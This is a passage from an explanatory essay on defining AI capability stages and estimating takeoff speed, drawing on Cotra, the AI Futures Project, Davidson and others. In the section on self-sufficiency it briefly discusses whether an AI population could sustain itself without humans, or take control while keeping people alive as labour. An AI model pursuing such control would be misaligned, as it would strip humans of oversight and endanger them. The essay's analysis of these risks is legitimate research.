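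The meaning of "twice the lead" depends on how the lead is measured. Suppose the best researcher's experiments are worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's, which is roughly what the Project assumes. Measured by subtraction, the best researcher leads the median by 2.7, so an AI that leads the best researcher by twice as much would be at 3.7 + 5.4, or about 9 times the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead measure the lead on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal ratios. The AI must then be 3.7 × 3.7 = 13.7 times as good as the best researcher, or about 51 times as good as the median.

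They also describe the requirement as a lead over the best researcher that is two doublings larger than the best researcher's lead over the median researcher. This matches the logarithmic rule only if the best researcher is exactly four times as good as the median. The table shows how good a SIAR must be, relative to the median researcher, under each reading.

| Best researcher relative to median | By subtraction | Twice the lead on a logarithmic scale | Two doublings more |
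|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 3.7 times | 9 times | 51 times | 55 times |
| 10 times | 28 times | 1,000 times | 400 times |

The two logarithmic readings happen to give nearly the same result with the Project's estimate. If the best researchers are ten times as good as the median, as some in the field believe, their results differ by more than a factor of two, and subtraction gives a far lower threshold than either.

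AI companies have set their own thresholds in their safety policies for when they need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "High" level, at which AI helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Its "Critical" level requires either an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist or progress so fast that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

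Anthropic's policy of the same year set one threshold at AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one at the point where about two years of progress at the earlier rate happens in one year. Google DeepMind's framework included a threshold for AI that can replace any team of Google researchers working on AI, at a similar cost.

A doubling of speed was enough for Anthropic's higher threshold, whereas OpenAI's required a fivefold increase. OpenAI's two conditions also seem to belong to different stages. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make AI software improve five times as fast, and a superhuman researcher twenty-five times. If those estimates are about right, OpenAI could reach "Critical" with an AI that only writes code, long before it had a superhuman scientist. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's measure includes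 progress from extra chips, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's does not.

*A Definition of AGI* has a similar stage, "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development without people and produce markedly better AI. The paper lists it separately from AGI, and some of the listed stages could come before or after AGI. An AI that is excellent at AI research but very poor at understanding videos would be Recursive AI but not AGI. If such an AI were built first, the most important stage for takeoff would arrive before AGI.

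### Able to manage without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines stages by imagining that the people disappear. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that apply to any industry:

- **Adequacy:** AI can produce something without any human work, even if output falls catastrophically.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people.
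- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

Farming has not reached even the first threshold. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but the machines would stand idle if all the farmers stopped work. Chess is past the third threshold, because a human working with a chess program can avoid losing games only by agreeing with every move it chooses.

Here is an example in which people and AI together produce 100 units.

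| Stage | People without AI | AI without people |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 60 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 50 | 5 |
| Parity | 30 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 5 | 105 |

The two columns don't have to add up to 100, because people and machines often depend on each other. In the parity row, removing either the people or the machines would cut the industry's output by about two-thirds.

Cotra has also defined full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She considers this somewhat beyond parity, and it probably is, but not necessarily. If people alone could produce 90 units and AI alone 80, and the AI could replace people well but added little to their work, the company would pass the 25% test without having reached parity.

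The AC is close to the parity threshold for coding, since it compares AI working alone with people working alone. Genewein and colleagues considered defining ASI as a system that performs about equally well with or without a large group of human helpers. That definition is close to the supremacy threshold, but they decided against it, partly because people might stay useful until very late in AI development if they could use AI themselves.

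Adequacy may be hard to detect. No company would hand its research to an AI that could barely keep it going, so the first adequate AI will probably be used to assist human researchers, and the company may never learn what it could have done alone. Cotra wrote in 2026 that AI seemed very close to adequacy in AI research and might already have passed it.

AI production is separate from AI research and includes the chips, the factories that make them, the equipment in those factories and the power stations. An AI company might still need human electricians after reaching supremacy in research, when its human scientists would only hinder the work.

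Cotra's most demanding idea, a self-sufficient AI population, combines the two. In another piece for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes it as a population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first it might fit more copies on the same chips by improving its software, but eventually it would have to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and repair its own robots. The "Self-Sustaining AI" in *A Definition of AGI* is a weaker version, because an AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself might still buy its electricity from people.

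Self-sufficiency depends on how people have deployed AI as well as on what it can do. Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude deployment, because an AI might be able to do a job that the law or its owners don't let it do. Cotra includes it because the self-sufficiency milestone is meant to answer whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But an AI might take control before then and keep people alive to do the physical work, so the danger could start before self-sufficiency.

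The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that this stage is near. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Lee and Cotra, Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Lee argues that robots are still too clumsy and break down too often, and that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is in its workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is so profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

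They also discuss weaker milestones, based on how many people an AI civilisation would still need. Cotra suggests that, with millions of robots, it might eventually need only thousands of people. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, because even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do the last 1%. Framing the disagreement in terms of the number of people needed is useful because that number could fall gradually for years before it reached zero.

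### One model on every scale

The rating of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in late 2026, depends heavily on the scale used. Part of the evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), a benchmark that gives AI agents real paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Judges compare the AI's work with what a human professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

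The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ("Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", November 2026).

Two equally good freelancers would each match or beat the other at least half the time, so a score of 50% would not mean that the AI was halfway to human level. Its average of 41.3% is a little below what an equally good professional would score, or further below if judges often call the work equal. The AI's results probably also vary widely between projects, with some that it nearly always completes well and others that it nearly always fails.

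An earlier Fable model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The table places Fable 5.2 on each scale on the assumption that it is at least as good at mathematics as that model.

| Scale | Likely place of Fable 5.2 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, mathematics alone | Virtuoso or Superhuman | A Fable model settled a famous open problem |
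| Levels of AGI, all tasks | Emerging, perhaps close to Competent | It matches professionals on fewer than half of the freelance projects |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Below 100 unless it can form lasting memories | Mathematics is worth only 10 points |
| Genewein and colleagues | Perhaps AGI, well short of ASI | It beats most adults at many tasks, but not large organisations at virtually all |
| AI Futures Project | Below SAR | AI companies still need human researchers |
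| Cotra, AI research | Near adequacy | It can do much of the work, but might get stuck alone |
| Cotra, AI production | Below adequacy | People still run the mines, factories and power stations |
| US government | Super Intelligence | It is AI |

The 41.3% figure supports opposite answers to whether Fable 5.2 is an AGI, depending on who the model is compared with. Genewein and colleagues use the median human, while Morris and colleagues use the median skilled adult. Most adults couldn't produce an architect's drawings or an animated video that a client would pay for, so the model does extremely well against the median adult. It usually loses to people who do such work for a living.

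The two scales differ even more in mathematics. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on *A Definition of AGI* in 2025, because the test covers what a well-educated adult might know, so a model that settles an open conjecture cannot score any higher. The same result is much more impressive by the standard of Genewein and colleagues, since mathematicians had failed to settle the question for more than eighty years. However, those mathematicians never worked as one coordinated team of thousands, and the standard requires an ASI to do as well in virtually every other field.

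Neither result shows whether the model is an AC. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are very different from the daily work at an AI company, and a model that is poor at animation may still be very good at writing training code. A test of the model's effect on AI research would be better evidence about takeoff than either result.

### When people stop being a useful measure

Anyone designing a scale that refers to people has to decide what tools those people may use. Burnell and colleagues would give humans and AI the same tools, and would test the whole AI system, including any built-in software, instead of the bare model. They admit that, oddly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when its developers connect it to better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Morris and colleagues think the answer may depend on the task. For example, it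 makes little sense to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with someone driving without any modern safety features.

The difficulty gets worse if the people are allowed to use AI, because they can always submit its answer. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting the experts to 2010-level technology, and the AI Futures Project does so by imagining a future AI dropped into the present day. A fixed date keeps the standard constant, but the comparison gradually becomes historical, and by 2035 few people will remember how an expert worked in 2010.

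Another problem with thresholds based on gaps between people is that the gap depends on who is in the group. Suppose the best researcher at a company is 3.7 times as good as the median one. A SIAR must then be 13.7 times as good as the best. If the company dismisses its weaker researchers until the best is only twice as good as the median, the requirement falls to four times, and the same AI could become superintelligent without improving. The Project's newer definition of ASI partly avoids this by defining the median professional as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who had taken the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained for the job.

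Such thresholds also assume that skill lies on a single scale that continues above the best human, which isn't true for some tasks. The best proofreader might catch 99.9% of errors and the median one 98%, but no AI can catch more than 100%. Counting missed errors instead of caught ones would solve that problem, but then the choice of measure would determine where superintelligence begins. There may also be no single number for an AI's lead as a researcher if it is far better than anyone at finding bugs but worse than most people at judging which projects are worthwhile.

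Psychologists have argued for a century about whether one general factor explains how people perform on different mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have had a parallel debate about general intelligence, largely without using the psychological research. Studies cited in *A Definition of AGI* provide some support for a common factor in AI, having found that many abilities rise together with the computing power used in training. This makes it reasonable to compare successive models on a single scale, but it is weaker support for saying that one model is exactly twice as far above the best human as that human is above the median.

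Above human level, most tests also stop showing how capable a system is. An AI that beats everyone in the sample is at the 100th percentile, whether it wins by a little or a lot. The Remote Labor Index has the same ceiling, because work far better than the professional's counts the same as work that is just as good.

Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI has no such ceiling, but nobody can run the test it calls for. Testing a single task would mean hiring tens of thousands of experts, taking away every tool invented since 2010 and waiting ten years. Old open problems are the best available substitute, because whole fields have already tried and failed to solve them.

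They work best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. A superhuman plan for a country's economy has no such check. Experts can recognise a plan somewhat better than their own, but given two plans far beyond anything they could have written, they may prefer the more familiar one.

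Judges can avoid this by looking at results. Cotra expects an AI that has reached supremacy in AI production to beat people at practically any physical goal whose success an alien could confirm, such as launching something into space or generating a certain amount of energy. Results are much harder to dispute than opinions about a plan, but they can take years, and some of the most important tests of whether an AI could take over, such as having it try to defeat a country's army, are too dangerous for any government to allow.

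A poor result doesn't prove that an ability is missing, either. Morris and colleagues cite DALL-E 2, an early image generator that could produce Expert-level pictures but might be only Competent in practice, because most users didn't know how to write good prompts. People who test an AI more capable than themselves may have the same difficulty with much more important abilities. Its successes can show that it has reached a stage, but it may fail only because they asked in the wrong way.

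## 2023 to 2026: estimating the time between stages

Most recent estimates of the time between stages are based on how much research separates them and how quickly AI could do it. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) established this approach. Davidson divides the work of improving AI into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. The length of takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them.

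Suppose this gap is a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing the gap takes four years. But AI does more of the research along the way, so growth speeds up and crossing the gap might take only two years. If the gap is a factor of 100, crossing it takes two years even without any speed-up. So a takeoff can be short because AI accelerates research, or because doing all the tasks isn't much harder than doing a fifth of them.

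Nobody has measured the gap. Davidson based the requirement for full automation on the computation it might take to train something like a human brain. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

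Davidson made a separate estimate for the period after AI takes over all AI research, which his main model was not designed to cover. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he estimated a 65% chance that software progress would keep accelerating without any more chips. In the typical case, this would raise effective compute by another factor of 100 to 1,000.

Epoch AI later built a less explosive model called GATE on the same foundations. In GATE, research has to be paid for out of the world's economic output, so better software doesn't automatically lead to more research. Its default settings also cap software efficiency at 10,000 times its current level, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model.

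### When each doubling takes less time

Whether software progress speeds up without more chips depends on a condition that Davidson, Daniel Eth and others have used. It comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas, which Ord works through for AI. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *L* is the amount of research labour, then

d*S*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

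Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software. A company with a fixed amount of computing power *C* can run twice as many AI researchers if its software becomes twice as efficient, so *L* = *C* × *S*. Substituting this and dividing by *S* gives the growth rate:

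growth rate of *S* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes three months.

| *λ* − *β* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold gain | Time for a million-fold gain |
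|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 0 | The same | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 5 years | 25 years |

The cases are hard to tell apart at first. After six months, software has improved about 4.5-fold in the top row, 4-fold in the middle row and 3.7-fold in the bottom row. With ordinary measurement error, a company might not know which case it was in until the differences had grown large.

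The trend in the top row can't continue forever, because by the tenth doubling software doubles in less than a month, while training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that companies might get around this delay, for example by continuing to improve a model after its main training or by training more efficiently to reach the same ability sooner. Nobody knows how much these methods can reduce the delay.

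Ord also points out that this is a model of growing labour, in which every gain in *S* provides more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making better researchers whenever that was more useful.

### How strong are the returns to research?

Researchers usually state the condition as *r* = *λ*/*β*, the "returns to research effort". Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1. The best recent evidence comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of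 full automation.

Data about human researchers is limited evidence for that conclusion. Computing power for experiments usually grew along with the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell how much progress either would have produced alone. Ho and Whitfill call for new evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

Forecasters also disagree about *r* because they measure software progress in different ways. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast implied about 4. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expect most of AI's economic value to come from doing ordinary work, think *r* is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data. The last column of the table assumes *λ* is 1.

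| Estimate | *r* | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | Near or below 1 | About the same, or longer |
| Davidson, by 2025 | 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 to 1.9 | 11% to 28% shorter |
| Davidson, 2022 | 2 | 29% shorter |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | About 4 | 41% shorter |

Davidson mainly asks how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also ask how much more an old algorithm would need to match a new model, which might be an enormous amount. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the best programs. Davidson doubles the estimate to allow for this, but they think doubling is too little.

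Measuring efficiency at old tasks does leave out new abilities. But the proposed alternative is almost impossible to measure, because nobody will spend a fortune training a 2015 algorithm to see whether it ever catches up with newer ones. If it never could, the estimate would be infinite, which would reflect the choice of measure more than the speed of research.

Even a high *r* matters only if software can still improve a great deal. In the simple model with *λ* equal to 1, software must improve about 130-fold for progress to become ten times as fast if *r* is 1.9, and a million-fold if *r* is 1.2. Erdil and Barnett expect *r* to drop below 1 before software has improved even tenfold.

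Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model this limit, the initial speed-up from automating research, and the diminishing returns to adding more researchers at once. They give about a 60% chance that AI would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

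The amount of improvement in a year of progress also depends on what is counted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that effective compute for training grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold if improvements made after the main training are included. Three years of progress could therefore mean a gain of more than 1,000-fold or more than 27,000-fold.

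Davidson and Houlden borrow an estimate of what a million-fold gain would mean from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company might start with 30,000 AIs as good as top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, and end with 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. To estimate the limits of software, they interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the brain. In a comment on the paper, one of the two accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range they had used, and that this should raise the chance of a dramatic intelligence explosion.

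### Experiments need chips

The doubling condition is based on the number of researchers and leaves out the chips they need for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a thousandth of the computing power for experiments, and most might spend their time waiting.

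The limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but researchers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. Chan and colleagues reasonably call the evidence mixed.

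Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to the argument that the slowest part of research limits the speed of the whole. They say that even if running experiments takes half of a project's time and AI can't run them any faster, the project can still become more than twice as fast if AI chooses much better experiments, because the company learns more from each one.

This answers the simplest form of the objection well, but it depends on the AIs' research taste. Millions of AIs with ordinary judgement might only produce a very long queue of ordinary experiments. The answer also works only if there are much better experiments to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there are, because the best human researchers seem far better than the median and show no sign of being close to a ceiling.

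### How AI 2027 turned 118 years into ten months

The April 2025 takeoff forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario estimates the time between stages more directly. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long the company's human researchers would need to complete it without AI help or more chips. They then guessed the progress multiplier at each stage, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone.

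They estimated that humans would need 4 years to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 19 more to reach a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 95 more to reach superintelligence. The multipliers at the four stages were 5, 25, 250 and 2,000.

With a constant multiplier of 5, the first step would take 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years. But the multiplier rises during the step, so the later part goes faster than the earlier part. If *h* is the human-only time covered so far and *m* is the multiplier at that point, a small advance d*h* takes d*h*/*m* of real time. Adding up these pieces gives the length of the step:

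*T* = ∫ d*h*/*m*(*h*)

If the multiplier rises exponentially from *m*₀ to *m*₁ over a human-only time *H*, the integral is

*T* = *H* × (1/*m*₀ − 1/*m*₁) ÷ ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

For the first step this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or about 0.40 years.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Time by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
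| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The formula turns 118 years of human research into about ten months. The published median for the first step is a little shorter because the forecast includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR. If the multiplier stayed at 5 throughout, the same research would take almost 24 years. The takeoff is therefore short mainly because the forecast assumes that every stage speeds up research far more than the one before.

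If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the median dates were July 2027 for a SAR, November 2027 for a SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. But the 80% interval for ASI ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The step from SIAR to ASI alone could take from four days to more than a century. In human-only time, the interval for that step was 2.4 years to a million years, although Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the upper end was probably too high. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they leave out uncertainty about the multipliers.

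### Where the numbers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years from two assumptions. The first is that building an AI equal to the median researcher takes about ten years of research, and matching the best researcher takes five more, which raises the total by a factor of 1.5. The second is that each doubling of total research multiplies an AI's research ability by the same amount. On this scale, a SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so it needs another factor of 1.5², or 2.25. That raises the total from 15 years to almost 34, which is 19 more.

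If it takes ten years instead of five to get from the median researcher to the best, the same calculation gives 60 years instead of 19. Nobody has data that could settle which is right. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, Lifland named the human-only times as the method's biggest weakness.

The multipliers come from a mix of small surveys and guesses. To get from a multiplier of 5 to one of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined every employee working 30 times as fast with the same chips, and so with a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. They guessed that this would cut progress per hour of thought to about 22%, which leaves a speed-up of roughly 7. They then raised the estimate to account for 30 times as many workers of the highest quality and lowered it because copies share blind spots, arriving at 26.

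The 22% came partly from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median estimate was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because, they reasonably argued, researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power. Without that adjustment, the speed-up would have been about 14 instead of 7.

They also tried multiplying the gains from each way a SAR could help, such as catching bugs before experiments start and choosing better projects. The result was 417, which they gave no real weight because it felt too high. They were probably right to distrust it, but a method that can produce 417 or 26 depends heavily on its users' judgement.

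A blogger called titotal made a similar complaint in 2025 about AI 2027's other forecast, for when a superhuman coder would arrive. Titotal said that the model had very little empirical support, that its authors had chosen, without good evidence for its shape, a curve that could shoot to infinity, and that a graph they had shared online didn't represent the model's typical predictions. Lifland, answering for himself and Kokotajlo, admitted several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 reward. But he defended intuitive estimates, arguing that no model could include every important factor and have good data for all of them. He thought their model was still the "least bad" available.

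The reply is partly fair, because a guess written down as a number is easier to criticise than an unstated one, and titotal's criticism did lead to changes. But the best available model can still be unreliable. The objection applies even more strongly to takeoff, since forecasters can at least extend measured trends towards a superhuman coder, but nobody has yet observed the stages after it.

Lifland later found another error in the forecast for the superhuman coder. The forecast assumed that an AI that doubles the speed of research would keep software improving twice as fast for as long as the company used it. But improvements get harder to find, so the pace drops unless the AI also gets better. The takeoff calculation does not have this error because its human-only times already account for the growing difficulty.

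### Research taste and the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model that includes additional chips as well as better software. It has three phases:

1. **Automating coding.** The model extends the trend in time horizons until an Automated Coder (AC) arrives, and adjusts it for changes in computing power, research labour and help from AI.
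2. **Automating research taste.** AI does the coding, and its research taste improves until it reaches the SAR stage.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI does all the research and keeps improving until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The second phase is short if the first AC already has good taste, if automated coding greatly speeds up research, or if taste improves quickly. Lifland recalls that in the model, even unlimited coding labour makes software progress only about fifteen times as fast, because the company's chips and its ability to choose experiments are still limited. By contrast, an AI with five times better taste learns five times as much from the same chips.

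This leads to a new version of the doubling condition. Suppose each tenfold improvement in software takes twice as much accumulated research as the last, but also makes the AI's taste three times as good. The AI then has twice as much research to do and does it three times as fast, so each step takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity", because progress would keep speeding up even without more chips or better coding.

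If the two numbers are swapped, each step requires three times as much research as the last, but the AI does it only twice as fast. Each step then takes one and a half times as long as the one before, so progress slows and the explosion ends. The AI may still improve a great deal, but the company has to wait for more chips to reach superintelligence in a reasonable time.

Lifland's median settings produce no taste-only singularity, because if only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027, each equivalent doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Lifland's settings are very uncertain, however, and the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. AI Futures Project results range from a takeoff from SAR to ASI in a few months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives.

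The main unknown is how quickly research taste improves as AI gets better in general. The Project estimated this by combining survey answers about the gap between median and top researchers with the speed at which AI has crossed the human range in other fields. Crossing that range took three years for labelling photographs and about 49 for chess, and research taste does not obviously resemble one more than the other. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that essentially no public research had measured the improvement in taste directly.

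Chip growth also links when takeoff starts to how long it lasts. The Project expects computing power to grow more slowly in the 2030s, so in the model a later AC usually means a slower takeoff. Kokotajlo was not sure this is right, because a late AC would have a large overhang of accumulated chips to exploit, especially if the first version used them very inefficiently, and that could make takeoff faster.

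Lifland adjusted the results by hand:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The second change is large. Lifland made it mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds factories and speeds up the wider economy, all of which could restart a takeoff that had stalled for lack of computing power. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. These reasons are sensible, but the model alone makes a three-year takeoff slightly less likely than not, and it becomes likely only after Lifland applies his judgement. Kokotajlo adjusted his estimates in the same direction, and said he trusted the model less about the speed of takeoff than about when it would start.

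In the interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from AC to superintelligence, with about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. The Project has since shortened its forecasts. Subtracting one median date from another does not necessarily give the median time between the stages. Lifland's median date for an AC was 2032 and for a TED-AI about 2035, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

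Long tails can put the median dates of two stages further apart than the median time between them, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, suppose an AC is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2036, and the next stage is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10 years more. The median date for the AC is 2031 and the median gap is two years. But across the nine equally likely combinations, the median date for the next stage is 2037, six years after the median date for the AC.

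### Estimates without a takeoff model

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, gave looser estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) for two gaps that both start with an AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The "superhuman gap" ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though a different AI may be best in each field. The "Bostromian superintelligence gap" ends when an AI with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century of technological progress in a year.

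| Gap | 25% chance it is shorter than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman gap | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Bostromian superintelligence gap | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander argues that in many fields AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. He adds that programs in chess and Go took only a few years to get from first beating a professional to beating them all. This fits Go much better than chess. In chess, about 18 years passed between a program's first tournament win over a grandmaster, in 1988, and programs overtaking the best human. Alexander also gives reasons the gap could be longer, including the shortage of training data above human level and the possibility that an AI with some brilliant abilities will keep making stupid mistakes.

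The second gap is longer because developing a new technology takes more than a clever plan. People normally discover the next technology by working with the current one, in many places and for many purposes. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a hundred years of technological generations into a single year. But people already make more technological progress in a year than they did between 4100 and 4000 BC, so a speed-up of that size is possible in principle.

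Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and generally sides with Lifland over Kokotajlo, so his estimates are not independent evidence. He also admits he can't fully follow the argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow algorithmic progress.

AI researchers as a group have expected a much slower takeoff. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 60% chance within thirty years. In the 2023 survey, the median chance of explosive growth within two years was 20%, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

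These answers are several years old, and most of the respondents had probably not thought about takeoff in detail. The surveys also use a very demanding definition of human-level machine intelligence: machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines would be at least as advanced as a TED-AI. Lifland's median forecast is that a TED-AI will arrive more than a year after the AC and less than a year before superintelligence. So the researchers gave a 10% chance to a step that Lifland thinks will probably take less time than they allowed, even though they were starting from a machine at least as capable.

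## 2025 to 2026: more computing power or new methods

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that, without AI help, researchers would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The researchers might spend those years building larger versions of the same system or waiting for somebody to have a new idea. A company can't schedule a new idea the way it can schedule the building of a larger system. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Nobody yet knows whether the methods of 2026 are extendible far past human level.

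### What a superhuman coder might lack

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at four years by imagining four things that might separate an SC from a SAR. The table's last column uses their forecast's assumption that AI makes research five times as fast at the start of the step and twenty-five times as fast at the end.

| What the SC lacks | Probability | Time for humans alone | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
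| Nothing, or very little | 15% | None | None |
| Practice in new training environments | 25% | 2 years | About 2 months |
| Practice in new environments that also need more computing power | 30% | About 5 years | About 6 months |
| Something that requires a scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years | About 6 months |

The first superhuman coder (SC) might already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. A great scientist may also differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge, which a model can learn from text.

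A training environment is a set of practice tasks with a way to score the results. To train an AI to do research, a company might ask it to replicate a paper, or to predict an experiment's result before running it. If those tasks are about as big as the ones used to train the SC, the company only has to design and test them. But it might need tasks in which a large team of AIs works on one project for the equivalent of years, and training on those could be too expensive until algorithms become more efficient.

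In the scientific case, more practice of the same kind doesn't help. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that a scientist may have to learn from very little data, which an engineer can mostly avoid. They also say that it is much easier to check whether code passes its tests than whether research advances the field.

Their numbers imply a 70% chance that the step needs no new science. That figure is less certain than it looks because, as they admit, the new training tasks may not have reliable right answers. If the methods that worked for coding don't solve this problem, the step will need new science. The 30% chance that new science is needed therefore depends heavily on whether companies can find a good way to score research.

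They expect closing even a scientific gap to take years instead of decades. As evidence, they cite progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. They say this took about a decade, but it took about six years. The example is still weak evidence because they chose it from barriers researchers have already overcome.

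The six-month estimate in the last row is also optimistic, because it depends on AI becoming steadily more helpful as the work goes on. If the SC gets no better at research until somebody finds the missing idea, the speed-up stays at five and the step takes a year. If fast coding does little to help people find ideas and only doubles the pace, the step takes two and a half years. Needing a new method would make the next stage harder to predict, but not necessarily far off.

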